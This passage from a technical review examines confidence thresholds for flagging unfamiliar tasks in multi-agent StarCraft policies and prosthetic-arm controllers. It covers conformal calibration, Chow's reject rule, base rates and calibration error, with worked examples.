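| Either camera | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| Both cameras | 45.6% | 0% |

Requiring both cameras to agree made the detector about as weak as the worse camera alone. If the rule required all five agents on a StarCraft team to agree, one agent with a poor view of the battle could weaken the detector in the same way.

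Römer and colleagues combined an observation score with an action-uncertainty score. With constant thresholds, raising an alarm when either score crossed its threshold caught 93% of failures, but only 43% of successful runs had no false alarm. Requiring both scores to cross caught 59% of failures, and 87% of successful runs had no false alarm.

### Combining time steps

A detector can also raise an alarm only when low confidence lasts. A running median over five steps is the middle of the latest five values, so one or two low values have little effect on it. For confidences of 90%, 88%, 35%, 91% and 89%, the median is 89% and the mean is 79%. The drawback is that the alarm comes later. If confidence falls from 90% to 30% and stays there, the median drops below 50% at the third low step and the mean at the fourth.

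Römer and colleagues compared several ways of using scores over time to detect failures in robot tasks. Judging each step separately flagged most successful runs. Adding up the scores in a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. They also tried an earlier method that adds up scores from the start of the run. It could be more accurate, but its alarms came much later, and it recognized failures mostly because failed runs lasted longer and so built up higher totals. A StarCraft detector that kept a running total could similarly flag long battles rather than unfamiliar ones.

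Smoothing does not remove the problem of repeated checks. A 200-step battle still contains 196 overlapping five-step windows, and any of them can cause an alarm.

### Setting the threshold from familiar episodes

Liu and colleagues use familiar data to choose a threshold that a high share of familiar inputs pass, instead of fixing it at 50%. This works for any score and any number of classes, and it requires no unfamiliar examples. For a StarCraft team, someone could run the finished policy on familiar battles not used in training and record the lowest combined confidence in each. With 200 battles and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest of these minimums, and nine battles would fall below it.

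Danesh and colleagues instead use percentiles to generate candidate thresholds. They collect scores from 64 runs, take every tenth percentile as a candidate, and choose the one that earns the highest average reward in a validation test. Their choice depends on how useful the expert's help is, not on a target false-alarm rate.

The fifth percentile of the confidence values pooled from all time steps does not determine how many familiar battles cause a false alarm. Suppose there are 100 familiar battles of 200 steps each. Of the 20,000 values, 1,000 lie below this threshold. If they all come from five battles, 5% of battles cause a false alarm, but if there are ten in every battle, every battle causes one. Pooling also gives long battles more weight than short ones, and it makes the sample look larger than it is, because neighboring steps are so similar.

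Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured the effect of pooling on agents that follow written directions through buildings. At each step, their method uses action probabilities to build a set of plausible actions that aims to include the correct one at a chosen rate. For one agent and a target of 90%, a threshold from pooled steps included the correct action 85.4% of the time, while a threshold based on the worst step of each episode included it 96.5% of the time. At a target of 70%, the figures were 60.8% and 89.7%. The test buildings were new to the agents, which may explain some of the shortfall from pooling. The episode-based threshold also made the sets less useful by increasing their average size from 2.6 to 6.7 actions at the 90% target.

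### Conformal thresholds

A percentile from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate. Conformal prediction adds a small correction that turns it into a guarantee. Let each calibration episode's score be one minus its lowest combined confidence, so that higher scores are more suspicious. For n episodes and a target false-alarm rate α, calculate

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, and the detector raises an alarm as soon as a new episode exceeds it. The probability of any false alarm during a new familiar episode is then at most α.

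Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs and a target of 5%, so k is 19 and the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new run causes a false alarm only if its score is higher than all of them. If each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, the chance of this is 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 runs, k would be larger than n, and only an infinite threshold, which never raises an alarm, would keep the guarantee. A 1% target needs at least 99 runs.

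This argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new episodes would not change their joint probability. Independent battles from the same distribution satisfy it. Only whole episodes have to be exchangeable. Time steps within an episode generally aren't, since each depends on those before it, and *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) explicitly allows them to be correlated. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also calibrates on the maximum of each smoothed run, and it warns that sensor drift or hardware wear can invalidate the guarantee after deployment.

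The score must also be fixed before calibration. If someone picks the window length or the combining rule because it works well on the calibration battles, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. *OGAM* (2026), a monitor for robot policies, reuses its successful runs to estimate the typical score for each task, so it claims no such guarantee. Römer and colleagues used one set of runs for both training and calibration. They acknowledged that their proof requires separate sets but found that using one set worked well in practice.

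Even when the assumptions hold, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent battles, about one calibration set in seven would produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. The 5% is also an average over tasks. If four team mixes are equally common, it could mean 20% on one mix and 0% on the other three. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) avoids averaging over tasks by setting a separate threshold for each one, but a TRAMA team isn't told which task it has.

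The guarantee does not cover missed detections. Unfamiliar battles are not exchangeable with the calibration battles, but the detector works only if their scores also differ. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that its failure scores on successful runs stayed much the same when the tasks were new. This helps a failure detector by keeping false alarms low on tasks the policy can handle, but a detector meant to flag unfamiliar tasks would miss them if its scores were equally stable.

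A constant threshold may also be too lenient for most of a battle if confidence is usually low at the start, when agents have seen little, because the lowest values then come from the opening steps. Römer and colleagues tested two kinds of threshold that change over time, requiring both of their signals for an alarm. A conformal band, which keeps the guarantee for the whole run, caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs. A separate quantile at each time step caught 91% of failures, but the share of successful runs without an alarm fell to 65%. This second method has no guarantee for the whole run, because the chance of a false alarm can accumulate across steps.

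*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits false alarms over a whole episode in another way. Its monitor accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds, and compares the total at step t with

a^(T − t) / α,

where T is the last step and a is at least 1. With α at 5%, the threshold ends at 20, and a larger a makes it start higher. The probability of a false alarm at any point in the episode is at most α, even though the monitor checks at every step. Applying this to task classes would require a measure of evidence with a known statistical limit on familiar battles, and raw confidence has no such limit.

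## The StarCraft test on unseen tasks

Na and colleagues proposed their 50% threshold in an appendix, after running their finished policies on StarCraft tasks not used in training. They did not calibrate it on familiar battles. They reported win rates and returns from more than a thousand TRAMA battles, but plotted the class predictions for only ten.

### Six settings

The policies had trained on SurComb4, where every battle starts in the Surrounded formation, with the agents' team in the middle of the map and the enemies around it. In the other formation, Reflected, the enemies' positions mirror the team's. The test used three groups of team mixes, each with Surrounded starts only and with both formations, for a total of six settings, five of them new to the policies. In the table, C is a Colossus, S a Stalker and Z a Zealot.

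| Team mixes | Surrounded starts only | Both kinds of start |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mixes: 2C3S, 2C3Z, 3S2Z, 1C2S2Z | Familiar | OOD 3 |
| Slightly changed mixes: 2S3Z, 1C4S, 1C3S1Z | OOD 1 | OOD 4 |
| Single-type teams: 5C, 5S, 5Z | OOD 2 | OOD 5 |

Every OOD 1 team differs from a trained mix by one unit. For example, replacing one Colossus in 2C3S with a Stalker gives 1C4S. Each OOD 2 team has only one unit type and shares at most three units with any trained mix. Na and colleagues expected OOD 5 to be the least like training because it changes both the mix and the positions.

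A task counts as unseen if some of its states and observations do not occur in the training tasks, even if others do. A 1C4S team that loses a Stalker and a 2C3S team that loses a Colossus are both left with one Colossus and three Stalkers. An unfamiliar battle can therefore become similar to a familiar one as units die. A detector may be most likely to recognize an unfamiliar task early in the battle, when the agents have also made the fewest observations.

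Some battles in OOD 3 are familiar because they start in the Surrounded formation with a trained mix. Only the Reflected battles are unfamiliar, so a detector that flagged every battle in OOD 3 would raise some false alarms.

### Wins and returns

Na and colleagues compared TRAMA with QMIX, QPLEX and EMC, which have no class predictor. They trained each method four times with different random seeds and planned 50 battles per trained model in each setting, or 200 per method. Like TRAMA, the other three methods combine the agents' action values into a single team value. QMIX requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's value rises, QPLEX allows a wider range of combinations, and EMC adds a curiosity reward. TRAMA mainly uses QPLEX's way of combining values, so QPLEX is the closest of the three to TRAMA without trajectory classes.

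The table gives win rates, with the mean return in brackets:

| Setting | TRAMA | QMIX | QPLEX | EMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70.7% (3.06) | 54.0% (2.20) | 66.7% (2.32) | 61.3% (2.35) |
| OOD 1 | 62.5% (2.71) | 47.5% (2.08) | 52.5% (2.25) | 43.0% (1.66) |
| OOD 2 | 28.0% (1.26) | 27.0% (0.94) | 26.5% (1.05) | 27.5% (0.77) |
| OOD 3 | 62.0% (2.31) | 46.5% (1.90) | 54.5% (2.03) | 52.5% (2.15) |
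| OOD 4 | 54.5% (2.32) | 35.5% (1.48) | 47.5% (1.99) | 36.5% (1.46) |
| OOD 5 | 22.0% (0.92) | 16.0% (0.53) | 21.5% (0.79) | 20.5% (0.61) |

TRAMA came first in every row, but its lead nearly disappeared on the single-type teams. In OOD 2 the four methods won 56, 54, 53 and 55 of their 200 battles, a spread that could easily be chance. Na and colleagues consider this reasonable, since TRAMA gains little from identifying a similar class when no trained task is similar. The three methods without a class predictor did about as badly, so weak class predictions are probably not the main reason TRAMA lost these battles.

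A large change of mix hurt TRAMA more than a change of formation. Its win rate was 43 points lower in OOD 2 than on familiar tasks, and 9 points lower in OOD 3. The 9-point drop understates the effect of the Reflected formation, because OOD 3 also includes Surrounded battles. If the two formations were equally common and TRAMA won Surrounded battles at the same rates as in the first three rows, it won about 53% of the Reflected battles in OOD 3, 47% in OOD 4 and 16% in OOD 5. Under these assumptions, the new formation alone lowered its win rate by 17 points with the trained mixes.

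The averages combine teams that may have had very different win rates. If the three OOD 2 teams were equally common, each fought about 67 battles, and nearly all of the 56 wins could have come from one team. Na and colleagues did not report results for each team, so it is unclear whether the team with the weakest class predictions also lost most often. Win rates also varied between trained models. In OOD 5, TRAMA averaged 22%, with a spread of ±14 points.

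The familiar row is probably based on fewer battles than the others. A win rate from 200 battles must be a multiple of half a percentage point, and 70.7%, 66.7% and 61.3% are not. All four rates in that row fit 150 battles, with 106, 81, 100 and 92 wins, which suggests that it covers three trained models per method instead of four. With samples this small, TRAMA's eight-point drop from familiar tasks to OOD 1 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the direction of the change is uncertain. The drop to OOD 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

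The returns are harder to interpret. A win earns 200 points, each enemy killed earns 10, and each unit lost costs 5. The environment then rescales the points so that, according to Na and colleagues, the highest possible return is around 3.5. A perfect battle against five enemies is worth 250 points. The best result short of a win is four kills without a loss, worth 40 points or about 0.56 after rescaling. A team that wins 70.7% of its battles could then average at most

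0.707 × 3.5 + 0.293 × 0.56 ≈ 2.64.

TRAMA's reported return on familiar tasks is 3.06, so the scale must differ from the one described. It may have varied between runs or team mixes.

TRAMA's return on familiar tasks was 32% higher than QPLEX's, but its win rate was only 6% higher. Na and colleagues suggest that one model may come closer to winning the battles it loses, or may specialize in tasks with higher rewards. Near-wins can explain only part of such a gap, since 40 points is small compared with 250. The win rates are the safer measure of how well the agents handled the unseen tasks.

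### Ten plotted episodes

The pooled box plots of class predictions cover four familiar episodes, three episodes from OOD 1, and three from OOD 2. Each box spans the first to the third quartile, and a line marks the median.

The agents were confident on the four familiar episodes, though in one they also gave some probability to a second class. Na and colleagues attribute this to unit mixes that look alike once some units have died. The confidence was mostly justified, as at the end of training on SurComb4 the predictor identified the correct cluster 92.5% of the time at the first step of a battle and 95.7% at step 30.

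In OOD 1, the agents assigned battles to the closest trained class, and their predictions were strong in two of the three episodes. A 50% threshold would probably fail to flag either as unfamiliar. But closeness to the training tasks does not guarantee a strong prediction, because a team can be close to several classes. The team 1C3S1Z, for instance, is one unit away from three of the four trained mixes.

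In OOD 2, Na and colleagues singled out one episode in which the agents made weak predictions. From this they concluded that a threshold "such as 50%" could detect highly OOD tasks.

The plots don't show whether that threshold would work, because they pool the predictions without showing when each was made or by which agent. Even if the box for the correct class lies entirely above 90%, almost 250 of the 1,000 predictions in a full-length battle could be below 50%. Those low predictions might all come from the opening steps, from one agent with a poor view, or from scattered moments throughout the battle. A rule that raises an alarm at the first low value would flag the episode in all three cases, while a rule based on the team's average might not flag it in any.

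A pooled plot can also seem to show weak predictions when each agent is certain. Suppose each box shows the probabilities for one class, as the discussion of the familiar episodes implies. If half the predictions give 95% to class 1 and the other half give 95% to class 2, both boxes stretch from near zero to 95%. Confidence is still 95% at every step, so an alarm that triggers below 50% would never go off.

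Dead units may also distort the plots. In this StarCraft environment, an agent whose unit has died receives an all-zero observation, but its copy of the predictor can still output probabilities. If the plots include these outputs, some of the apparent confidence or doubt comes from agents no longer in the battle.

Na and colleagues measured no detection or false-alarm rates, at 50% or any other threshold. They plotted no class predictions for OOD 3, 4 or 5, so the effect of the Reflected formation on confidence is unknown. The plotted episodes are too few to estimate detection or false-alarm rates, and episodes picked to illustrate a point are weaker evidence than randomly chosen ones. Even if a detector raised no alarm on any of four randomly chosen familiar battles, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

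### Adapting to a task or flagging it

Na and colleagues see two uses for class predictions on unseen tasks. A strong prediction may help the agents adapt, because tactics learned for one team may also suit a new team with most of the same units. A weak prediction may be a sign that the task is unlike anything in training.

These uses conflict in OOD 1. Its battles are unfamiliar, so a detector that raises no alarm has missed them. But TRAMA's agents won 125 of the 200 battles, so stopping them at every correct alarm would have prevented more wins than losses. In OOD 2 the agents lost 144 of 200, and stopping them would have made more sense. Na and colleagues proposed the threshold only for "highly OOD" tasks. A fair test of their proposal should therefore treat the single-type teams as its main target and report the OOD 1 teams separately.

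The evidence that a confident match helps the agents adapt is indirect. TRAMA led QPLEX by 10 points in OOD 1 and by 4 on familiar tasks, as one would expect if a confident match helped, but the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. TRAMA's action network also receives the agent's observations, so it might handle a slightly different team well regardless of which class the predictor outputs.

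Overriding the predicted class would directly test whether it helps the agents. Someone could run the trained policy on OOD 1 teams with the predicted class, then repeat the battles from the same starting positions while forcing each of the four classes in turn. If the agents won most often with the predicted class, it would be helping them. If they won equally often with every class, TRAMA's advantage would have to come from something else, such as better training of the action network. The test needs no retraining, because the class enters the action side of the policy as a one-hot vector that the experimenter can replace.

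Later work has focused more on adapting to new tasks than on flagging unfamiliar ones. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), cites TRAMA as a way to generalize without further training by matching new tasks with similar earlier ones. *TACTIC*, a method for StarCraft and traffic control, also conditions its agents on a trajectory class. Its stated results cover coordination, generalization and stability when tasks change, but not the detection of unfamiliar tasks.

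*TACTIC* would suit a detector in one respect. It trains the class predictor first and then freezes it, so the same observations produce the same probabilities while the rest of the policy keeps learning. In TRAMA the two parts train together, so a threshold chosen halfway through training could be wrong by the end. On SurComb4, the predictor's accuracy at the first step of a battle rose from 76.6% after one million training steps to 92.5% after five million.

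### A test on the same setup

Na and colleagues' code is public, and their six settings already include most of what a detection test needs. Hu and colleagues recommend changing one assumption at a time and defining success in advance. For this test, that means separating the two formations and reporting each team mix on its own. Ten mixes and two formations make 20 combinations, four familiar and 16 unfamiliar. Running 50 battles per combination with each of four trained models would take 4,000 battles.

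Each model would also need some familiar battles, say 200, to set its threshold, and these should not be reused in the test. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) and *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) both set their thresholds from held-out familiar data, with one score per trajectory.

During every battle, the experimenter would record each living agent's logits at each step. The experimenter has to fix the rule for combining them into a battle score before the test. One reasonable choice is to average the living agents' confidence at each step, take a running median over five steps, and use the lowest median as the battle's score. The experimenter could also compute other scores, such as entropy or energy, from the same logits and compare them without running more battles.

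The main results would be the false-alarm rate on the familiar combinations and the detection rate on each unfamiliar one, using both a 50% threshold and the calibrated threshold. A curve over all thresholds would give the AUROC for each combination. The 200 familiar test battles per model would be enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about three percentage points. Results should be reported separately for each model, because the four training runs could produce predictors with different typical confidence, and an average might hide one that never raises an alarm.

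Longer battles have more chances to produce a low score. Comparing scores after the first 10, 20 and 30 steps, using only battles still in progress at each point, would reduce this problem. It would also show whether the alarm comes early enough to act on.

Recording who won each battle would make the results easier to interpret. The experimenter could then see whether flagged battles within a single mix were more likely to end in defeat, which they can't tell from the averages for whole settings.

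The second is to train another set of policies on both formations, as Na and colleagues did for the related problem reSurComb4, so that the Reflected battles with trained mixes are familiar to the new policies. If the original policies raised alarms on these battles and the new ones did not, the alarms would reflect a gap in training. If both did, the Reflected formation might make the mix harder to recognize. The new policies should keep the four classes Na and colleagues used for SurComb4, not the eight they used for reSurComb4, because the same 50% threshold would mean something different with eight classes.

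## What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% would flag more of the single-type StarCraft teams, but also more of the familiar ones. It would block some correct class predictions along with the wrong ones. If the agents have to wait for confidence to recover, they would also act later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and what happens after an alarm. Measurements from prosthetic arms are useful here because a predicted movement class drives a motor and low confidence blocks the command.

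### Accuracy and coverage

A classifier that can decline to answer is a selective classifier. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The accuracy–coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage at every threshold.

In an invented example, a class predictor classifies ten familiar battles with confidences of 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 45%. The predictions at 85%, 60% and 45% are wrong.

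| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 78% |
| 70% | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| 83% | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 88% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

A stricter threshold usually makes the accepted predictions more accurate, but it can also make them less accurate. Raising the threshold from 70% to 83% rejects two correct predictions and keeps the wrong one made with 85% confidence, so accuracy falls.

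The last column shows what a perfect ranking would achieve, with every right prediction above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If a fraction *a* of all predictions is right, the best possible accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*. Real classifiers fall short because some inputs are ambiguous, such as the view of a Stalker that sees only two Zealots. A classifier may also be too simple for the problem, or its confidence may rank easy inputs below hard ones.

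Rabanser and Papernot found that the shortfall grows as inputs move away from the training data. They tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system, and confidence became worse at separating easy inputs from hard ones. A curve measured on familiar battles can therefore overstate how well the same threshold works on unfamiliar ones. In the extreme case of a team of five Colossi, every accepted prediction is an error.

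### Chow's rule

The curve shows which combinations of accuracy and coverage are available, but not which one to choose. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), makes the choice from two costs. Let a wrong answer cost w, a refusal cost r and a right answer nothing. If a prediction has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p)w on average. Refusing is cheaper when this exceeds r, which means when

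p < 1 − r/w.

If an error is five times as bad as a refusal, r/w is 0.2 and the threshold is 80%. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

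It can be hard to choose a numerical penalty for refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses an alternative in which the designer instead sets a target error rate for accepted predictions. The threshold then only has to be strict enough to meet that target.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a predictor is overconfident about only one team mix, for example, a higher threshold for that class would correct for this without rejecting more battles from the other classes.

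Unfamiliar inputs cause a more basic error in the probabilities. A class predictor's 90% is conditional on one of its classes being right. If there is also a 20% chance that the task is unfamiliar, the probability of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. With a threshold of 80%, Chow's rule would accept the prediction at 90% but reject it at 72%. The predictor doesn't supply the 20%, so that estimate has to come from another source.

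### When most alarms are false

How likely an alarm is to be correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose 20 of 1,000 battles are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar battles and 5% of familiar ones. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

A stricter threshold lowers that share further. The middle row below repeats this example, and the other two use equally invented rates:

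| Threshold | Unfamiliar battles flagged | Familiar battles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 20 (50%) | about 10 of 980 (1%) | 50% |
| Middle | 16 of 20 (80%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 25% |
| Strict | 19 of 20 (95%) | 147 of 980 (15%) | 11% |

The strict threshold detects three more unfamiliar battles than the middle one but produces 98 more false alarms. This could still be worthwhile if a missed detection is disastrous and a false alarm wastes a few seconds.

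A much larger share of the same detector's alarms are correct when unfamiliar battles are common. If 200 of the 1,000 battles are unfamiliar, the middle threshold gives 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 80% are correct. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases. A test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar battles therefore gives a misleading estimate of how often alarms are correct in use.

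### A threshold on a prosthetic arm

*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, 2026) measured how a confidence threshold affects the commands sent to a 3D-printed arm. Thirteen healthy adults with intact limbs each attended three sessions, where they opened the hand, closed it or bent the wrist while three sensors recorded electrical signals from their forearm muscles. The controller divided the signals into 0.6-second windows, starting every 0.4 seconds. For each window, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, gave a probability for each movement.

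The controller sent a command only if confidence was at least 65%; otherwise the arm kept its previous position. The predicted movement class selects the motor command directly, whereas TRAMA's trajectory class is one of several inputs to its action network. These results are therefore only an analogy for task-class confidence.

Without a threshold, the controller was right in 80.2% of windows from people it had not trained on, ranging from 63.1% for one participant to 91.8% for another. With a confidence threshold of 65%, it rejected 17.6% of windows with trained movements and was right in 92.6% of the rest. The other 7.4% of accepted windows were wrong despite meeting the threshold. If every correct prediction had ranked above every wrong one in confidence, accuracy at the same coverage would have been 97.3% (80.2/82.4).

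The full controller also used voting. It collected the last five accepted predictions and sent the most common one. Shinde and colleagues ran the same windows through four versions, which separates the effect of the threshold from that of voting. The last two columns are calculated from their results:

| Version | Wrong share of commands | Windows rejected | Median delay | Right commands per 100 windows | Wrong commands per 100 windows |
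|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% | 0.60 s | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| Threshold only | 8.6% | 15.1% | 1.14 s | 77.6 | 7.3 |
| Voting only | 9.4% | 2.7% | 1.68 s | 88.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 5.0% | 18.4% | 1.95 s | 77.5 | 4.1 |

Together, the threshold and voting cut the share of commands that were wrong, which Shinde and colleagues call false actuation, from 19.80% to 5.00%. Each achieved much of this reduction alone, but they removed some of the same errors, so the combined rate was higher than the 4.08% expected if their effects had been independent.

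A threshold can only withhold commands, so it can't increase the number of correct ones. Voting can replace a wrong prediction with a correct one, and it raised the number of correct commands from 80.2 to 88.2 per 100 windows. The 2.7% of windows that voting rejected were at the start of a movement, before there were five predictions to count.

The threshold prevented far more wrong commands per refusal when used without voting. On its own, it prevented 12.5 wrong commands per 100 windows and caused 15.1 refusals, which is worthwhile if a refusal is less than 83% as harmful as a wrong command. Added to voting, it prevented only 5.1 more wrong commands and caused 15.7 more refusals, so a refusal must be less than about a third as harmful as a wrong command for the addition to be worthwhile. These calculations leave out the delay.

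The threshold alone almost doubled the arm's median delay, because the arm had to wait for a window with enough confidence. Voting added more delay because it needed several windows. Counting nine predictions instead of five would have reduced the share of wrong commands from 5.0% to 3.5%, but it would have added another 1.08 seconds and rejected another 5.2% of windows. Shinde and colleagues consider the delay a main limitation of their design. In 15 trials with the physical arm, visible movement began an average of 2.3 seconds after the start of a gesture, and one of the three failures occurred because the threshold rejected the start of a genuine gesture.

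### Rest, shifted sensors and untrained movements

Shinde and colleagues also tested three kinds of input outside the training conditions. Confidence separated resting muscles from trained movements with an AUROC of 0.842. The AUROC was 0.784 when they moved the sensors about two centimeters along the arm, and 0.741 for untrained movements from a public dataset. Rejecting an input from displaced sensors may block a good command, because the movement still has a correct class. Untrained movements should always be rejected, but they were the hardest to detect.

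The margin between the two highest probabilities did better on all three, with AUROCs of 0.861, 0.812 and 0.768.

At the 65% threshold, the controller rejected 80.9% of resting windows and 81.5% of untrained movements. The figure for untrained movements is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.741, because a detector that rejects 81.5% of unfamiliar inputs and only 17.6% of familiar ones would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.82. The rates may come from different sets of familiar windows, so the 81.5% figure warrants some caution.

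Even when the muscles are at rest, the threshold would let through many unwanted commands. Ten seconds of rest contain about 25 windows, and about five of them would pass. Voting would stop some of these. But if a person wears the arm all day, most windows may contain no intended command. Suppose 900 windows in 1,000 contain none, and the threshold rejects 80.9% of them. It would accept the other 172, along with 82 of the 100 windows with intended movements. About two-thirds of the accepted commands would be unintended, even though nearly all the rejections would be correct.

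In *Big data in myoelectric control*, Eddy, Campbell and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker signal with a neural network. They trained it on recordings from 306 people and tested it on 306 others. The network treated each gesture as a single event, such as a wrist movement that dismisses a phone call. Their unknown gestures were finger snaps, finger guns, thumbs-up signs and pointing, recorded from a separate group of people.

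The network gave more than 99.9% confidence to 97.3% of the known gestures, but also to 85% of the unknown ones, so a 50% threshold would have rejected at most 15% of the unknown gestures. A threshold of 99.99% rejected 4.4% of the known gestures and raised accuracy on the rest from 92.6% to 94.5%, but it rejected only 23.0% of the unknown ones. A threshold can therefore improve accuracy on familiar inputs while missing most unfamiliar ones.

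In *A Study on Rejecting Non-Target and Misclassified Motions*, Iwai and Wang (2026) used film sensors that measure how the skin deforms as muscles move. Nine people performed six intended hand and wrist motions over twelve sessions. In seven of the sessions they also bent the wrist sideways, a motion the classifier had not learned. One method rejected a motion if the entropy of a neural network's class probabilities was too high. It rejected 71.7% of the unknown motions, but also 32.3% of the intended ones.

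The neural network correctly classified 93.0% of the motions it accepted, compared with 84.5% for a support vector machine that couldn't reject any. Because these are different kinds of model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The session results imply that the neural network would have been right about 83% of the time without rejection, a gain of about ten percentage points from rejecting motions.

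Most of the rejections of intended motions were unnecessary. On average across sessions, the network had misclassified only 37.3% of the rejected motions. Rejection rates also varied widely because Iwai and Wang used the same threshold for everyone. It rejected 8.6% of intended motions in one session and 71.3% in another. Iwai and Wang consider rejection rates near 30% generally incompatible with stable use of a prosthetic hand.

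Their own, less strict method used six yes-or-no classifiers, one per motion, and rejected a motion unless exactly one returned yes. It rejected only 14.5% of intended motions but detected only 42.7% of unknown ones.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rejecting Novel Motions in High-Density Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Using Hybrid Neural Networks*, included typing, handwriting and using a mouse among the movements outside their trained set, because a person might do these while wearing the sensors. They reported over 95% accuracy in identifying and rejecting unfamiliar movements. Their score measured how badly a separate network reconstructed the input, not confidence in a class, but rejecting more unfamiliar movements still meant rejecting more of the trained ones.

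### What calibration can and cannot correct

Chow's rule treats confidence as a probability of being right. A predictor is calibrated if this is accurate at every level:

P(prediction is right | confidence = t) = t.

Among predictions with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a predictor is from this. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences:

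ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n predictions. Suppose 60 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while 40 have an average confidence of 65% and 75% are right. The differences are 5 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. The predictor is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show the direction.

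Shinde and colleagues' random forest had an ECE of 0.147. Its trees rarely all agree, so averaging them tends to pull probabilities away from 0 and 1. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to the observed share of right predictions, reduced the ECE to 0.038. Eddy and colleagues' network was clearly overconfident. On known gestures, 97.3% of its predictions had confidence above 99.9%, so a calibrated network would have been right at least 97% of the time, but it was right 92.6% of the time.

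Calibrating the confidence scores usually doesn't improve the detector, because it doesn't make them better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose calibration changes every 65% to 80% and keeps all predictions in the same order. A threshold of 80% then rejects the same windows as 65% did before. The AUROC and the accuracy–coverage curve also stay the same. Calibration does help someone choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

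Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides all logits by the same number before the softmax, which can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one battle has class probabilities of about 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, and another has 51%, 16.3%, 16.3% and 16.3%. Dividing the logits by two leaves the first battle's confidence near 50% but lowers the second's to 37%, so the second now ranks below the first. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but hardly changed the gap between the accuracy–coverage curve and the best possible one. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the ranking more.

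Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data, because calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of inputs. Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of the familiar battles it classifies with 90% confidence. It could also be 90% confident about a battle with five Colossi, where it has no chance of being right. For a set of such battles, accuracy is zero at every level of confidence, so the ECE equals the average confidence. With four classes, that average is at least 0.25, however well the predictor is calibrated on trained mixes.

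Calibration fitted to familiar battles can't distinguish them from unfamiliar ones, because it applies the same curve to both. In TRAMA, it would also match confidence only to the chance of picking the right cluster, not the right team mix.

### The response determines the cost

In Chow's rule, the cost of refusal is the cost of whatever happens instead. The simplest response is to do nothing. Eddy and colleagues explain that this can be reasonable for gesture control, because ignoring a gesture is better than ending a phone call by mistake, which takes longer to correct. The user can repeat an ignored gesture, so a false alarm delays them by a second or two, although frequent false alarms would make the device frustrating.

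A controller could instead switch to a fallback, such as a simpler policy that works moderately well on many tasks. This helps only if the fallback does better than the original policy on the flagged inputs as a whole. Suppose a fallback wins 40% of all StarCraft battles, and the 20 unfamiliar battles in the earlier example have single-type teams. TRAMA won 28% of such battles and 70.7% of familiar ones. If the flagged battles are typical of their kind, switching in the 16 flagged unfamiliar battles gains about 2 wins, but switching in the 49 flagged familiar ones loses about 15, so the fallback does more harm than good even though it is better on unfamiliar teams. To break even, the detector could raise only about six false alarms per 1,000 battles.

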